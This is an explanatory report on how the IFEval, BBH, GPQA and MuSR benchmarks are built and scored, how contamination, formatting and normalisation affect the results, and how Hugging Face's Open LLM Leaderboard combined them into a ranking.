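# IFEval, BBH, GPQA and MuSR: how benchmark scores are used to compare language models, and why they are disputed

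## What is a benchmark score?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed marking rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. This report covers language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and it produces an answer by picking one token after another. A benchmark score summarizes many such answers as one number, usually the percentage marked correct.

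Benchmarking goes back to the late 1950s and early work on pattern recognition. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the method as splitting the available data in two, letting model builders do as they like with the training set, and ranking their models on the test set. This method suits language models badly because their developers train them on enormous crawls of the web, so whoever runs the test usually cannot tell whether a model has already been trained on the questions.

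Four public benchmarks are often used to compare language models. IFEval (Instruction-Following Evaluation) consists of requests with explicit conditions, such as a keyword that the reply must include, and a program checks whether the reply meets them. BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH, contains 23 tasks in arithmetic, logic, language and general knowledge on which earlier language models did not outperform people. GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) contains four-option science questions that specialists wrote to be hard for anyone outside their field. MuSR (Multistep Soft Reasoning) contains puzzles of about a thousand words, such as murder mysteries, that require combining facts from across the text.

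In 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely downloadable models, included all four benchmarks and two others in the second version of its public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. Its staff had started the ranking after finding it nearly impossible to reproduce the scores in papers and marketing releases, according to the company's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*.

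### From question to mark

Suppose that a benchmark contains this invented item, an item being one question or prompt:

> A train leaves at 09:40 and the journey takes 85 minutes. When does it arrive?
> (A) 10:55  (B) 11:05  (C) 11:15  (D) 11:25

An evaluation harness, the software that puts items to a model and marks the answers, places each item in a prompt. The prompt starts with an instruction to choose one option and may also include a few other questions with their correct answers, followed by the item itself and a cue such as "Answer:". The practice of including solved questions dates from when language models did little more than autocomplete text. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that these examples showed such a model what sort of text should come next, and that test designers have typically used between three and eight. The Open LLM Leaderboard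 gave three before each BBH item and none before the items of the other three tests, according to Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation*.

The harness can then score the model in one of two ways. The first is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options, without generating any text. After the cue, the model might assign a probability of 0.20 to the token A, 0.45 to B, 0.25 to C and 0.05 to D, with the remaining 0.05 spread over all other tokens. B has the highest probability of the four and is the correct answer, so the model gets one point. It would also have got one point if B had been at 0.26 and the next option at 0.25, because the size of the margin doesn't affect the score.

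Some harness settings compare the full text of the options instead of their letters. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long options are at a disadvantage. A one-token option with a probability of 0.3 beats a four-token option whose tokens each have a probability of 0.7, because 0.7 to the fourth power is 0.24. A common fix is to divide the logarithm of each option's probability by the option's length, as Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who develop the harness that Hugging Face used, describe in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024). In the example above, the long option then wins, with a probability per token of 0.7 against 0.3.

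These choices change scores a lot. Biderman's team ran several models on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, in two formats. In the first, the model saw only the question, and the harness compared the probabilities of the answer texts. In the second, the model saw all the options with letters, and the harness compared the probabilities of the letters. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, scored 56.7% in the first format and 81.3% in the second. GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model, fell from 38.0% to 26.6%, about the score expected from random guessing. After reading GPT-NeoX-20B's outputs, the team concluded that it had failed to follow the lettered format, so its low score there is poor evidence of how much science it had learned.

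The other way to mark the item is to let the model write a response and then extract its answer. The model might work out that 85 minutes is an hour and 25 minutes, that an hour after 09:40 is 10:40 and that another 25 minutes makes 11:05, and end with "Therefore, the answer is (B)". Reasoning written out before the answer is called a chain of thought. The harness searches only for the letter, usually with a text pattern. To make the search easier, the prompts for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, asked for that exact closing phrase.

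This method goes wrong when the harness extracts the answer. A model that ends with "It gets in at five past eleven" has solved the problem, but a harness that searches for a letter in brackets finds none and gives no point. Biderman and colleagues warn that without the extraction code or the model's raw answers, outsiders can hardly tell whether a score reflects correct answers or just the right format. Lambert says prompt formatting can reduce a score from 60% to nearly zero. The written answer can also differ between runs because the model normally picks its tokens partly at random, whereas its probabilities for the options stay the same apart from tiny numerical differences.

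The best way to score a model depends on its training. Developers first train a base model, which learns only to continue text. In an example from Lambert, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006 with George W. Bush, then drifted to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. An instruction-tuned model has had further training to answer requests, and one such model, Tülu 3 405B, answered the same prompt in two clear sentences. A harness can easily miss the answer in a base model's rambling output, so testers tend to score base models by probabilities and instruction-tuned models by the text they write.

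Outside testers also have a practical reason to score the written answer, because many companies that sell online access to their models reveal only some of the probabilities or none. The written answer is arguably the better measure for a chatbot anyway, because that is what users read. But the two methods do not always agree on the same multiple-choice test, according to research that Biderman and colleagues cite, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows which method produced it.

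### Chance level and standard error

A model gets 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one, and its score is the average. If our train question is part of a 200-item test and the model gets 120 items right, it scores 60%.

Some of those points may come from lucky guesses. Chance level is the score expected from random guessing: 25% with four options, 50% with two. A model that could solve 47% of the items and guessed randomly on the rest would, on average, also score about 60% on a four-option test. Chance level can vary even within a benchmark. In the leaderboard's version of MuSR, the murder mysteries had two options, the team-allocation problems three and the object-placement problems five, so a score of 50% was at chance level on the murder mysteries but well above it on the object-placement problems. IFEval has no options to guess among. Raw percentages from different tests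 are therefore not directly comparable.

Luck also enters through the choice of items. Another 200 questions of the same kind would have contained a few more that the model happens to get right, or a few fewer. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error. For items marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

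where p is the score as a proportion and n the number of items. With p = 0.6 and n = 200, that is the square root of 0.24/200, or about 0.035: three and a half percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives the usual 95% confidence interval, here from roughly 53% to 67%. Precision is expensive, because n sits under a square root. Halving the error takes four times as many items.

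The formula assumes that the items are independent and numerous. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using this kind of calculation with fewer than a few hundred items. In an extreme case, if a model gets 20 out of 20, then p is 1, p(1 − p) is 0, and the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the model might still get other questions wrong.

A score can describe how well a model does on exactly these questions or how well it would do on the wider population of questions like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, makes this distinction. Miller's formula applies to the second meaning, since he treats the items as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. Under the first, the choice of items introduces no error, and only the variation between runs remains. Most people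 who quote a score have the second meaning in mind, because hardly anyone cares about 200 particular questions.

### Contamination, overfitting and saturation

A larger sample of items does not correct for contamination, which is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Contamination is like a student coming across the exam paper before the exam, and it can happen unintentionally. Developers crawl public web pages for training text, and some of those pages contain benchmarks. Users also type benchmark questions into chatbots, and Lambert notes that these questions can pass into the training data of later models.

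Anyone who has a model's training data can check it for contamination. Tülu 3's developers searched popular open training sets for runs of eight tokens that also occurred in test prompts, and found overlaps with several well-known benchmarks. One training set of mathematics problems, for example, included items from the MATH benchmark. When a developer keeps the training data secret, outsiders have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour, which is much weaker evidence. Contamination alone does not establish that a score is too high, because the model may not have retained the test items.

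Overfitting to a benchmark is a gain on the test without an equal gain in the ability the test is meant to measure. A student who has never seen this year's physics exam may drill old ones until she knows the examiner's habits, and her mark may then improve more than her physics. A leaked exam could produce the same gap, so contamination is one cause of overfitting, but not the only one. Biderman and colleagues report that people tuned models to the formatting of the Open LLM Leaderboard, down to the separators in its prompts, instead of improving the underlying skills.

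Practice of this kind can be hard to judge. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has met three school mathematics problems of a certain type with one that has met ten thousand. The first model may need real reasoning to solve the next problem, while the second may need to do little more than complete a familiar pattern. The guide also counts the appearance of a benchmark's own practice examples in the training data as contamination, a wider use of the word than the one here. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) treats using knowledge of the test's tasks during training as distinct from contamination and not as malpractice. That seems right, since nobody accuses a student of cheating for doing past papers. Such training still distorts comparisons, because a weaker model that has had it can outscore a stronger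 one that has not.

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. If the ten best students in a school all get 97 or 98 out of 100, the exam cannot rank them, and this may be because they have all learned the subject. The practical maximum may also be below 100, because some of the last items that models miss have a wrong answer in the key.

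Writers define "saturated" differently. Hugging Face applied the word to benchmarks on which models had caught up with people. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) object that models can pass the human level and still differ measurably from one another. They call a benchmark saturated only if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the top models are indistinguishable but not close to that score, they call it stagnation, as when the best students all get about 40 out of 100 on an exam and nobody knows whether the students or the exam is at fault.

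By their index, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. The index measures how close together the top five scores are relative to chance error, so some of the 29 may be cases of stagnation. The four benchmarks with private test items were about as saturated as the 56 public ones, which suggests that saturation does not point to leaked questions, although four is a small sample.

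## What do the four tests ask, and how are answers marked?

BBH came out in October 2022, MuSR in October 2023, and IFEval and GPQA in November 2023. BBH, GPQA and MuSR were meant to contain items that the models of the day could not solve. IFEval was mainly meant to contain items that a program could mark without subjective judgment. Each design limits what the score can measure.

### IFEval

Many instructions that people give to a chatbot have no clear test of success. For example, two readers can disagree about whether a reply has the funny tone the user wanted. Human graders are slow and expensive, and models that grade other models also make mistakes. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) therefore tests only instructions that a simple program can check, such as "write at least 25 sentences".

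IFEval uses 25 types of instruction. Some set the length of the reply in words, sentences or paragraphs. Others require or forbid keywords, set the language, ban commas, require all capital letters, or specify a format such as bullet points, a title in angle brackets, or JSON, a data format that software can read.

The benchmark has 541 prompts, each with at least one such instruction. To make them, the team added one to three random instructions to each request, such as "write an essay". Random combinations can be impossible, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words, so the team used a language model to find the illogical prompts and removed them. They then used a model to reword the rest, because a model might otherwise do well only by recognising one fixed phrasing. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

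Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, a page from a UK government collection of benchmark code, gives a typical prompt. The model must summarize the Wikipedia article on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, in at least 300 words, without commas, and with at least three sections highlighted in markdown, which marks emphasis with asterisks. A response that began "Sure, here is the summary:" and continued with 320 words, three highlighted sections and no other commas would break one of the three instructions because of the comma after "Sure".

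Under strict marking, the program checks the reply exactly as the model wrote it. Under loose marking, it also checks versions with the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these removed. Including the original, that makes eight versions, and the model gets credit for an instruction if any of them follows it. The reply about Raymond has no commas once its first line is removed, so it gets credit for avoiding commas. Removing the asterisks also removes the highlighting, but the reply still gets credit for highlighting because the original has it.

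| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| No commas | fail | pass |
| At least three highlighted sections | pass | pass |
| At least 300 words | pass | pass |
| **Prompt-level result** | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| **Instruction-level result** | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

At prompt level, the model gets a point only if it follows every instruction in the prompt. At instruction level, it gets a point for each instruction it follows, and the harness pools the instructions from all prompts. If the test had just one more prompt, with one instruction, which the model followed, its strict scores would be 50% at prompt level (1 of 2) and 75% at instruction level (3 of 4). Both loose scores would be 100%.

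Under loose marking, harmless politeness doesn't make an answer fail, but some real failures also pass. If the limit is under 100 words, a 105-word answer passes if its first line has ten words, because removing that line leaves 95. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the loose scores to supplement the strict ones.

"Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models" reported results for two models in 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 76.9% at prompt level and 83.6% at instruction level under strict marking, and 79.3% and 85.4% under loose marking. PaLM 2 S, a small Google model, ranged from 43.1% to 59.1% on the same four scores. A model's IFEval result can therefore vary by eight points or more for the same replies, depending on which score is used. The Open LLM Leaderboard used the two strict scores, while Inspect Evals averages all four, which would give GPT-4 81.3%.

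None of the four scores depends on the quality of the reply. A model could answer the prompt about Raymond by writing "Raymond was a count." 80 times, with asterisks around three of the sentences. That reply would have 320 words, no commas and three highlights, so it would get full marks even under strict marking. A careful summary with one comma in the middle would fail at prompt level under both strict and loose marking. The program also doesn't compare the reply with the Wikipedia article, which a model without web access could not have opened.

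The same is true of an example that Zhou's team published. The model has to say who built the first artificial ice rink, but the program checks only whether the reply has fewer than 487 words. The model's reply named John Gamgee, London and 1876, and passed. A reply of the same length that named the wrong person would also have passed.

Hugging Face accepted this trade-off when it chose the test for its leaderboard, since ignoring the content is what makes such rigorous marking possible. The skill is useful to a company that feeds a model's output into other software and needs the JSON to be valid every time. But a high score is only weak evidence that a model will follow an instruction such as "be tactful" or "explain this to a child". Zhou's team wanted more kinds of instruction and prompts closer to real use. Developers can also easily train models on the 25 instruction types, because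 the list is short and public. Other researchers later built a benchmark called IFBench to expose this weakness.

### BBH

BBH is a selection of tasks from a much larger benchmark, BIG-bench. According to Kearns (2026) in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 450 authors from 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks to BIG-bench. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues made the selection in 2022 to find what language models still could not do. They dropped any task with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples or no scores from human raters, as Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) recount in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*. They also dropped tasks that a program could not mark as multiple choice or by an exact match with the right answer. They then removed every task on which the best reported model had beaten the average rater, which left 23 tasks.

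Some writers count 27 tasks in BBH rather than 23 because some of the tasks have subtasks, as *Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models* (2025) makes clear. Two tasks, one about ordering objects and one about swapping them, each come in versions with three, five and seven objects. BBH has 6,511 items in all, with at most 250 in each task or subtask.

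In the BBH task "tracking shuffled objects", the only difficulty is keeping track of who has what. In one example, Alice starts with a yellow ball, Bob with a blue one and Claire with a pink one. Claire and Alice swap, then Alice and Bob, then Claire and Bob. Which ball does Bob have at the end? After the first swap, Alice has pink and Claire has yellow. After the second, Bob has pink and Alice has blue. After the third, Bob has yellow, which is the correct answer.

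Each item in "Snarks" has two nearly identical sentences, and the model must pick the sarcastic one. In one item, both sentences begin "Yes, because having interests and actively researching them is a huge". The sarcastic one ends in "waste" and the other in "deal".

In "causal judgement", the model reads a short story and predicts how a typical person would answer a question about it. In one story, a man with no experience of guns decides to shoot his neighbour. His hand slips and the shot goes wild, but the bullet bounces off a boulder and injures the neighbour. The model is asked whether the man shot his neighbour intentionally, and the correct answer is "no". A philosopher could reasonably argue for "yes", but that answer is marked wrong because the question is about what most people think.

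Suzgun's team also wanted to know whether chain of thought would help, so they wrote two sets of solved examples for each task, one with only the answers and one that included the reasoning. For example, the reasoning for "not ((not not True))" is that "not not True" is True, so the whole expression is "not True", which is False.

The reasoning made a large difference. With it, Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on computer code, beat the average human rater on 17 of the 23 tasks (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026, *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*), and Google's PaLM did so on 10 (*Reactor Mk.1 performances*, 2024). So even in the year of its release, BBH was closer to a list of tasks that models could not do when they had to answer straight away than a list of tasks they could not do at all.

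The ball problem suggests why. A model that answers immediately has to work out the final colour from all three swaps at once. If it instead writes down who has which ball after each swap, it only has to work out one swap at a time, because it computes each new token from all the text so far, including what it has written.

The solved examples may not have taught the models to reason. Schaeffer and colleagues rewrote the examples so that the reasoning was nonsense but the final answers were still correct. One rewritten example explained that English does not permit multiple negatives, so "not not True" becomes "not True". Averaged over all the tasks, Codex did almost as well with the nonsense as with valid reasoning, and better than with examples that gave only the answers. The team also found mistakes in Suzgun's original examples for at least three tasks. In an arithmetic example, −41 turned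 into −61 halfway through, but the solution still arrived at the correct answer of 123.

The experiment tested only one model, Codex. It also scored only final answers, so Codex may have reasoned soundly despite the bad examples. But valid logic in the examples can't have been the main reason they helped. Perhaps they helped mostly by getting the model to write more before answering.

On the Open LLM Leaderboard, models did not write out answers to BBH questions. Kearns explains that the harness took the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, so every question received one. In *Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models*, models saw three examples with reasoning and then wrote out their own. Both results are called "BBH scores", but they should not be compared, given how much chain of thought helped Codex.

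The leaderboard also changed BBH's contents. Hugging Face lists 24 subtasks. It leaves out three, multistep arithmetic, sorting words alphabetically and closing sets of brackets, presumably because their answers don't come from a short list of options. The same page still describes multistep arithmetic as part of the test. The staff kept a task about counting objects, where the answer is a number, by turning the possible totals into 19 options.

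Researchers at Google DeepMind later examined BBH's weaknesses to build a harder successor. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight of the 23 tasks have only two options and another five have at most five, so random guessing earns a good number of points. The items are short, at about 700 characters on average, and most take only a few steps to solve.

Some tasks also have shortcuts. In one, the model reads drawing commands from a web graphic and names the shape they produce. The answer is "triangle" whenever there are exactly three straight-line commands, so a model can get those items right by counting those commands, without working out the shape. Kazemi's team also report that the best models had passed 90% by early 2025.

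The total is hard to interpret because it averages scores on tasks as different as detecting sarcasm, recommending films and tracking ball swaps. Schaeffer and colleagues found that Codex's high average with chain of thought came from large gains on the algorithmic tasks, while its scores on the language tasks rose only slightly or even fell. A reader who saw only the average could wrongly conclude that Codex had improved on every task.

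### GPQA

David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues wanted GPQA to have questions that a clever outsider could not answer even with a search engine. Such questions help researchers study how people can supervise an AI system that knows more than they do, but their main use has become testing the AI systems themselves.

The GPQA team hired people who had or were working towards PhDs in biology, physics or chemistry. One of them wrote each question, with four options. A second expert in the same field tried to answer it and gave comments, and the writer could then revise it once. Another expert then tried the question. Finally, three skilled people from other fields tried it with unrestricted access to the web.

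The whole dataset cost roughly $120,000, not counting Rein's own salary. The experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. By a rough estimate, each question took 30 minutes to write, 15 for each of the two expert checks and 20 for each of the three outside attempts, for a total of two hours, or about $200. The outsiders actually spent over 35 minutes on the average question, partly because the team paid large bonuses for correct answers. Their effort matters because a low score would prove very little if they had given up after two minutes.

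The authors ask people not to publish the questions in plain text, and Hugging Face makes users request access to the dataset, both to keep the questions out of training data. Here is an invented question of the same general kind, though probably easier than most of the real ones:

> A chemist adds bromine to trans-but-2-ene. She then treats the product with a strong base, which removes one hydrogen atom and one bromine atom from each molecule in a single step. What is the main product?
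> (A) (Z)-2-bromobut-2-ene  (B) an equal mixture of (E)- and (Z)-2-bromobut-2-ene  (C) (E)-2-bromobut-2-ene  (D) 3-bromobut-1-ene

The answer is C. The E and Z forms have the same atoms and bonds and differ only in how the groups sit around the double bond. In the first reaction, the two bromine atoms attach to opposite faces of the molecule. In the second, the hydrogen and the bromine also have to leave from opposite sides. An outsider can look up both reactions in minutes and still choose A, because the answer depends on following a three-dimensional arrangement through both steps, which organic chemists do routinely.

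The outsiders got 34% of the questions right, compared with the 25% expected from blind guessing. If they guessed blindly whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew about 12% of the answers.

The experts who checked GPQA's questions agreed with the question writer 65% of the time. In about a quarter of the remaining cases, they said or showed afterwards that they had made a mistake. Adding those cases, about 9% of the total, gives 74%, the other figure people often quote. The last 26% is a mixture, in unknown proportions, of faulty questions and mistakes the experts did not acknowledge. So 74% is an estimate of how many questions have an answer specialists can agree on, not of what a specialist would score in an exam.

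The dataset has three versions. The extended set contains every question the team collected, the main set has 448, and the Diamond set, which most people now use, has 198. A question got into Diamond only if both expert checkers answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear mistake. Most of the outsiders also had to get it wrong, as Zollicoffer and colleagues note.

The choice of version affects the comparison with people. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page from a company that tests AI models, gives 65% as the accuracy of PhD experts on the 198 Diamond questions. But that figure comes from the complete set, including questions that the team later filtered out because experts disagreed about them. The original checkers' results on Diamond can't serve as a baseline either, because questions were included on the condition that the checkers were nearly always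 right. A fair baseline needs new experts. OpenAI recruited PhD experts for the announcement of its o1 model in September 2024, and they scored about 70% on the Diamond questions. A model that scores 67% on Diamond is therefore above the often-quoted 65% but below the experts who took the same test.

GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out, slightly higher than people from outside the field who could use search engines. The same Artificial Analysis page now lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%.

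Marks on GPQA can also depend on formatting. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, gives no points for a reply on GPQA Diamond unless it contains "Answer:" followed by the chosen letter. A model with poor formatting can therefore score below 25%, the score expected from random guessing. The Open LLM Leaderboard avoided this problem by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the four options, but this meant the model could not work through the question before answering.

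People disagree about whether GPQA measures knowledge or reasoning. The opinion piece *gpqa is not a reasoning benchmark*, published by From the New World, argues that the test is often classed as a reasoning test but actually rewards specialist knowledge. Hugging Face also lists it under knowledge, while Zollicoffer and colleagues say the Diamond questions demand deep, multi-step scientific reasoning.

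The way Rein's team selected questions doesn't show whether GPQA tests knowledge or reasoning. They kept questions that specialists get right and outsiders get wrong, but specialists have both more knowledge and more practice in reasoning about their subject. The invented question above requires some of both. A chemist who has seen the same pair of reactions many times may answer it without reasoning, and so may a model that has read every organic chemistry textbook. It seems safest to read a GPQA score as a measure of how well a model answers hard exam questions in three sciences. Choosing among four options is also quite different from research, where nobody supplies the options and one of the harder parts is finding a question worth asking.

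### MuSR

Sprague, Ye and colleagues (2023) found in *MuSR* that most existing reasoning tests with many steps used stilted, artificial text, and that a program with a few rules could often solve them. Tests of common sense used more natural language but usually needed only a step or two. The researchers wanted each item to combine natural language with many steps. They call reasoning "soft" when its steps rest on what most people would accept as true rather than on strict logical rules.

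MuSR has 756 items: 250 murder mysteries, 256 object-placement problems and 250 team-allocation problems. GPT-4 wrote the stories but did not decide the correct answers, so the test is not circular even though GPT-4 was also one of the models tested.

First, a program creates two suspects and picks one at random as the murderer. The murderer gets three facts: a means, a motive and an opportunity. The innocent suspect gets two of the three, plus a fact that looks suspicious but has no bearing on the crime, such as gang membership. The solution is fixed before the story is written.

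Next, GPT-4 expands each of these facts into a tree. It has to come up with more basic facts that together imply the one above, normally two that will appear in the story and one piece of common sense that will not. It then does the same for the new facts, down to a set depth. A small invented tree for a suspect called Rosa might look like this:

- Rosa had the opportunity to kill Victor.
  - Victor died in his locked study. *(story)*
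  - Someone with a key can get into a locked room. *(common sense)*
  - Rosa had a key to the study.
    - Rosa watered the plants in the locked study whenever Victor was away. *(story)*
    - Victor never asked her to give anything back. *(story)*
    - Nobody can water plants in a locked room without a key. *(common sense)*

Simple checks reject steps that give too much away. In the mysteries, for example, the word "motive" is not allowed in the lower parts of the tree, so the reader has to work out the motive. If GPT-4 fails the checks three times in a row, the program cuts the branch there. A finished mystery involves about ten steps of reasoning and nine pieces of common sense.

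In the last stage, GPT-4 turns the story facts at the ends of the branches into prose. The reader learns about the plants and the locked study but never reads that Rosa had a key. When the team gave GPT-4 all the facts at once, it wrote something like a summary and left out about a third of them. So they had it write a separate chapter about each suspect and joined the chapters. In a trial with 25 stories, this more than doubled the length, to about 900 words, and the finished mysteries kept 95% of the facts.

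In the object-placement problems, the model has to say where a character would look for an object, given what that character knows. Characters move things around, and each of the others has a one-in-three chance of seeing any given move. The right answer is the last place the character saw the object go, or its original place if they saw no move, even if the object is now somewhere else. The story has to explain why someone missed a move. For instance, a barista is busy with the pattern on a customer's latte while the manager carries something from the fridge to the storage room.

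In the team-allocation problems, the model has to divide three people between two jobs. Each person has a skill of 0, 1 or 2 at each job, and each pair has a score for how well they work together. The story doesn't state these numbers, but includes remarks that reflect them, such as mentions of burnt dinners or old quarrels. If Ana has a 2 for cooking, Ben and Cem each have a 1 for cleaning, and Ben and Cem have a 2 as a pair, then having Ana cook while the others clean scores 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6. The program only accepts problems in which the best division scores at least two points higher than any other.

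Seven annotators, four of whom co-wrote the paper, tested whether people could solve the puzzles. They worked through 34 murder mysteries, 34 team allocations and 40 object placements, with three people answering each one. The majority answer was right for 94% of the mysteries, 95% of the object placements and all of the team allocations. The best annotator was an undergraduate who had not seen the dataset before, so the co-authors' inside knowledge was apparently not decisive. The samples are small, though, and the 94% (32 out of 34) has a standard error of about four percentage points.

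The annotators also had help, because their instructions explained how to solve each type of puzzle. The team tried GPT-4 with and without the same explanation. These are its scores in percent:

| | Murder mysteries | Object placement | Team allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 24.6 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4, story and question only | 64.8 | 43.0 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4, asked to think step by step | 65.6 | 41.8 | 64.4 |
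| GPT-4, with the explanation as well | 80.4 | 60.9 | 68.4 |
| GPT-4, with the explanation and a solved example | 86.0 | 72.3 | 88.4 |
| People, majority of three | 94.1 | 95.0 | 100.0 |

Chain of thought helped Codex greatly on BBH, but on MuSR it barely helped GPT-4 until the prompt explained the method. One likely reason is that each type of puzzle follows a rule that the story doesn't state. In the murder mysteries, the murderer is the suspect with a means, a motive and an opportunity. A reader who doesn't know this might reasonably accuse the man with the overwhelming motive and the gang membership. Missing instructions therefore explain some of the gap between GPT-4 and the human annotators in the upper rows, and only the last three rows allow even a partly fair comparison.

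Part of the remaining difficulty was calculation rather than reading. On team allocation, the researchers had GPT-4 estimate the hidden numbers from the story and write a program to find the best division. GPT-4 scored 77.2% this way, up from 68.4%, without being shown a solved example.

Weaker models did badly. With the explanation, Llama 2 70B Chat, an open model from Meta, got 48.8% of the murder mysteries right, no better than tossing a coin. Hugging Face also reported that few models on its leaderboard did better than random guessing on MuSR. But the leaderboard gave no explanation or solved example, and it compared the probabilities a model assigned to the options, so the model had to name the murderer immediately after reading the story. Scores near chance under those conditions are weak evidence of how well the same models would do if they could reason before answering.

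MuSR may also have a shortcut. Sprague and colleagues tested two simple programs on it. One accuses the suspect with the longest chapter and is right exactly half the time, which matches chance. The other answers every object-placement question with the location that the story mentions most often, and it scores 35.9%. Sprague and colleagues call both results near chance, but chance for object placement is 24.6%, and with 256 items a gap of 11 points is more than three standard errors. The second program also beat several language models, including Llama 2 7B Chat at 29.3%. A model that scores in the thirties on object placement may just be tracking how often the story mentions each location.

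Unlike the other three tests, MuSR is built by a procedure that can produce new stories, with deeper trees if necessary, when the old ones leak into training data or become too easy. But all the items of one type have the same structure. Every murder mystery has two suspects, one with three incriminating facts and the other with two and a red herring. A model could learn to look for the third fact and do very well on MuSR's mysteries without being good at solving mysteries in general.

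## How do separate scores become a ranking?

A ranking needs one number for each model, but the four tests produce several numbers on different scales. The Open LLM Leaderboard is a good example of how people combine them, because Hugging Face ran every test itself and published detailed results.

The first version of Hugging Face's ranking opened in 2023. By June 2024 the company had tested about 7,400 models, and more than two million people had visited the ranking in ten months. The staff then replaced all the tests. Models had caught up with people on several of them, including MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions whose answer key also contained mistakes. Questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had also turned up in the data that some developers used for instruction tuning.

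For the second version, the staff wanted well-made tests that could be marked reliably, had not been generally contaminated so far, and measured skills that users cared about. They chose GPQA for knowledge, MuSR for reasoning over long texts and IFEval for the behaviour people expect of a chatbot. BBH covered a mixture of skills, and its scores had tended to agree with people's preferences between models. The staff also added MMLU-Pro, a revision of MMLU with ten options per question instead of four, which experts reviewed to remove faulty questions. The last test, MATH Level 5, contains the hardest problems from a collection of high-school competition mathematics and requires the model to write its answer in a set format.

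*Challenging Human-Level Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some models moved by as many as 59 places in the ranking. Hugging Face changed the tests, the averaging and the software at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of that movement came from the harder questions. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct came first with an average of 43.02, and Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct was second with 36.67.

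The leaderboard stopped accepting models on 13 March 2025, after evaluating 4,576 on its second version. Clémentine Fourrier of Hugging Face announced this in a post titled "It's been a wild ride, folks". According to Kearns's summary, the team considered the ranking obsolete because models were getting better at reasoning and at acting as agents, abilities the six tests did not assess. The staff had picked BBH and MuSR as reasoning tests, but both required the model to choose an option without writing anything first, which may explain why the team thought reasoning was not assessed.

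The next day a Hugging Face user called burtenshaw declared the leaderboard "completed, retired, dead" and recommended several others in its place. One reply objected that those rankings covered only the big providers' models, so independent developers had lost the one place where they could compare their own. The person who wrote it had a stake in this, having submitted what they said was the top model built on Mistral 7B. But the complaint has some force, because nobody now runs all the models in the same way, which was the original point of the project. According to Hugging Face's *Leaderboards and Evaluations*, results for individual tests such as GPQA now appear on a model's page when someone publishes them in its repository.

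### Normalised scores

On the second leaderboard, the average used normalised scores, which put chance level at 0 and a perfect result at 100. With all scores in percent, the formula is

normalised score = (raw score − chance level) / (100 − chance level) × 100

Each GPQA question has four options, so the chance level is 25. A raw score of 40 is therefore normalised to (40 − 25)/75 × 100 = 20. If a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, the normalised score estimates the percentage of answers it knows. IFEval and MATH Level 5 have a chance level of 0, so normalisation doesn't change their scores.

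For a test with several parts, Hugging Face normalised each part and then averaged the results. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* works through an example for MuSR:

| | Chance level | Raw score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder mysteries | 50 | 70 | 40 |
| Object placement | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| Team allocation | 33.3 | 60 | 40 |
| **Average** | | 56.7 | 35 |

Judged by raw scores, this model looks much better at murder mysteries than at team allocation. After normalisation the two scores are equal, because each raw score is 40% of the way from the score expected by guessing to a perfect score.

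The 20 for object placement is wrong, though. In *Normalization for MuSR object placement*, recojt pointed out to the staff that those problems have from two to five options. A staff member replied that the formula assumed five throughout and that they might make it more precise later. Sprague and colleagues put the real chance level at 24.6%, so a model that guessed every time would get about 6 normalised points on object placement and 2 on MuSR as a whole. Two points is a small amount, but many models scored only 5 to 15 on MuSR.

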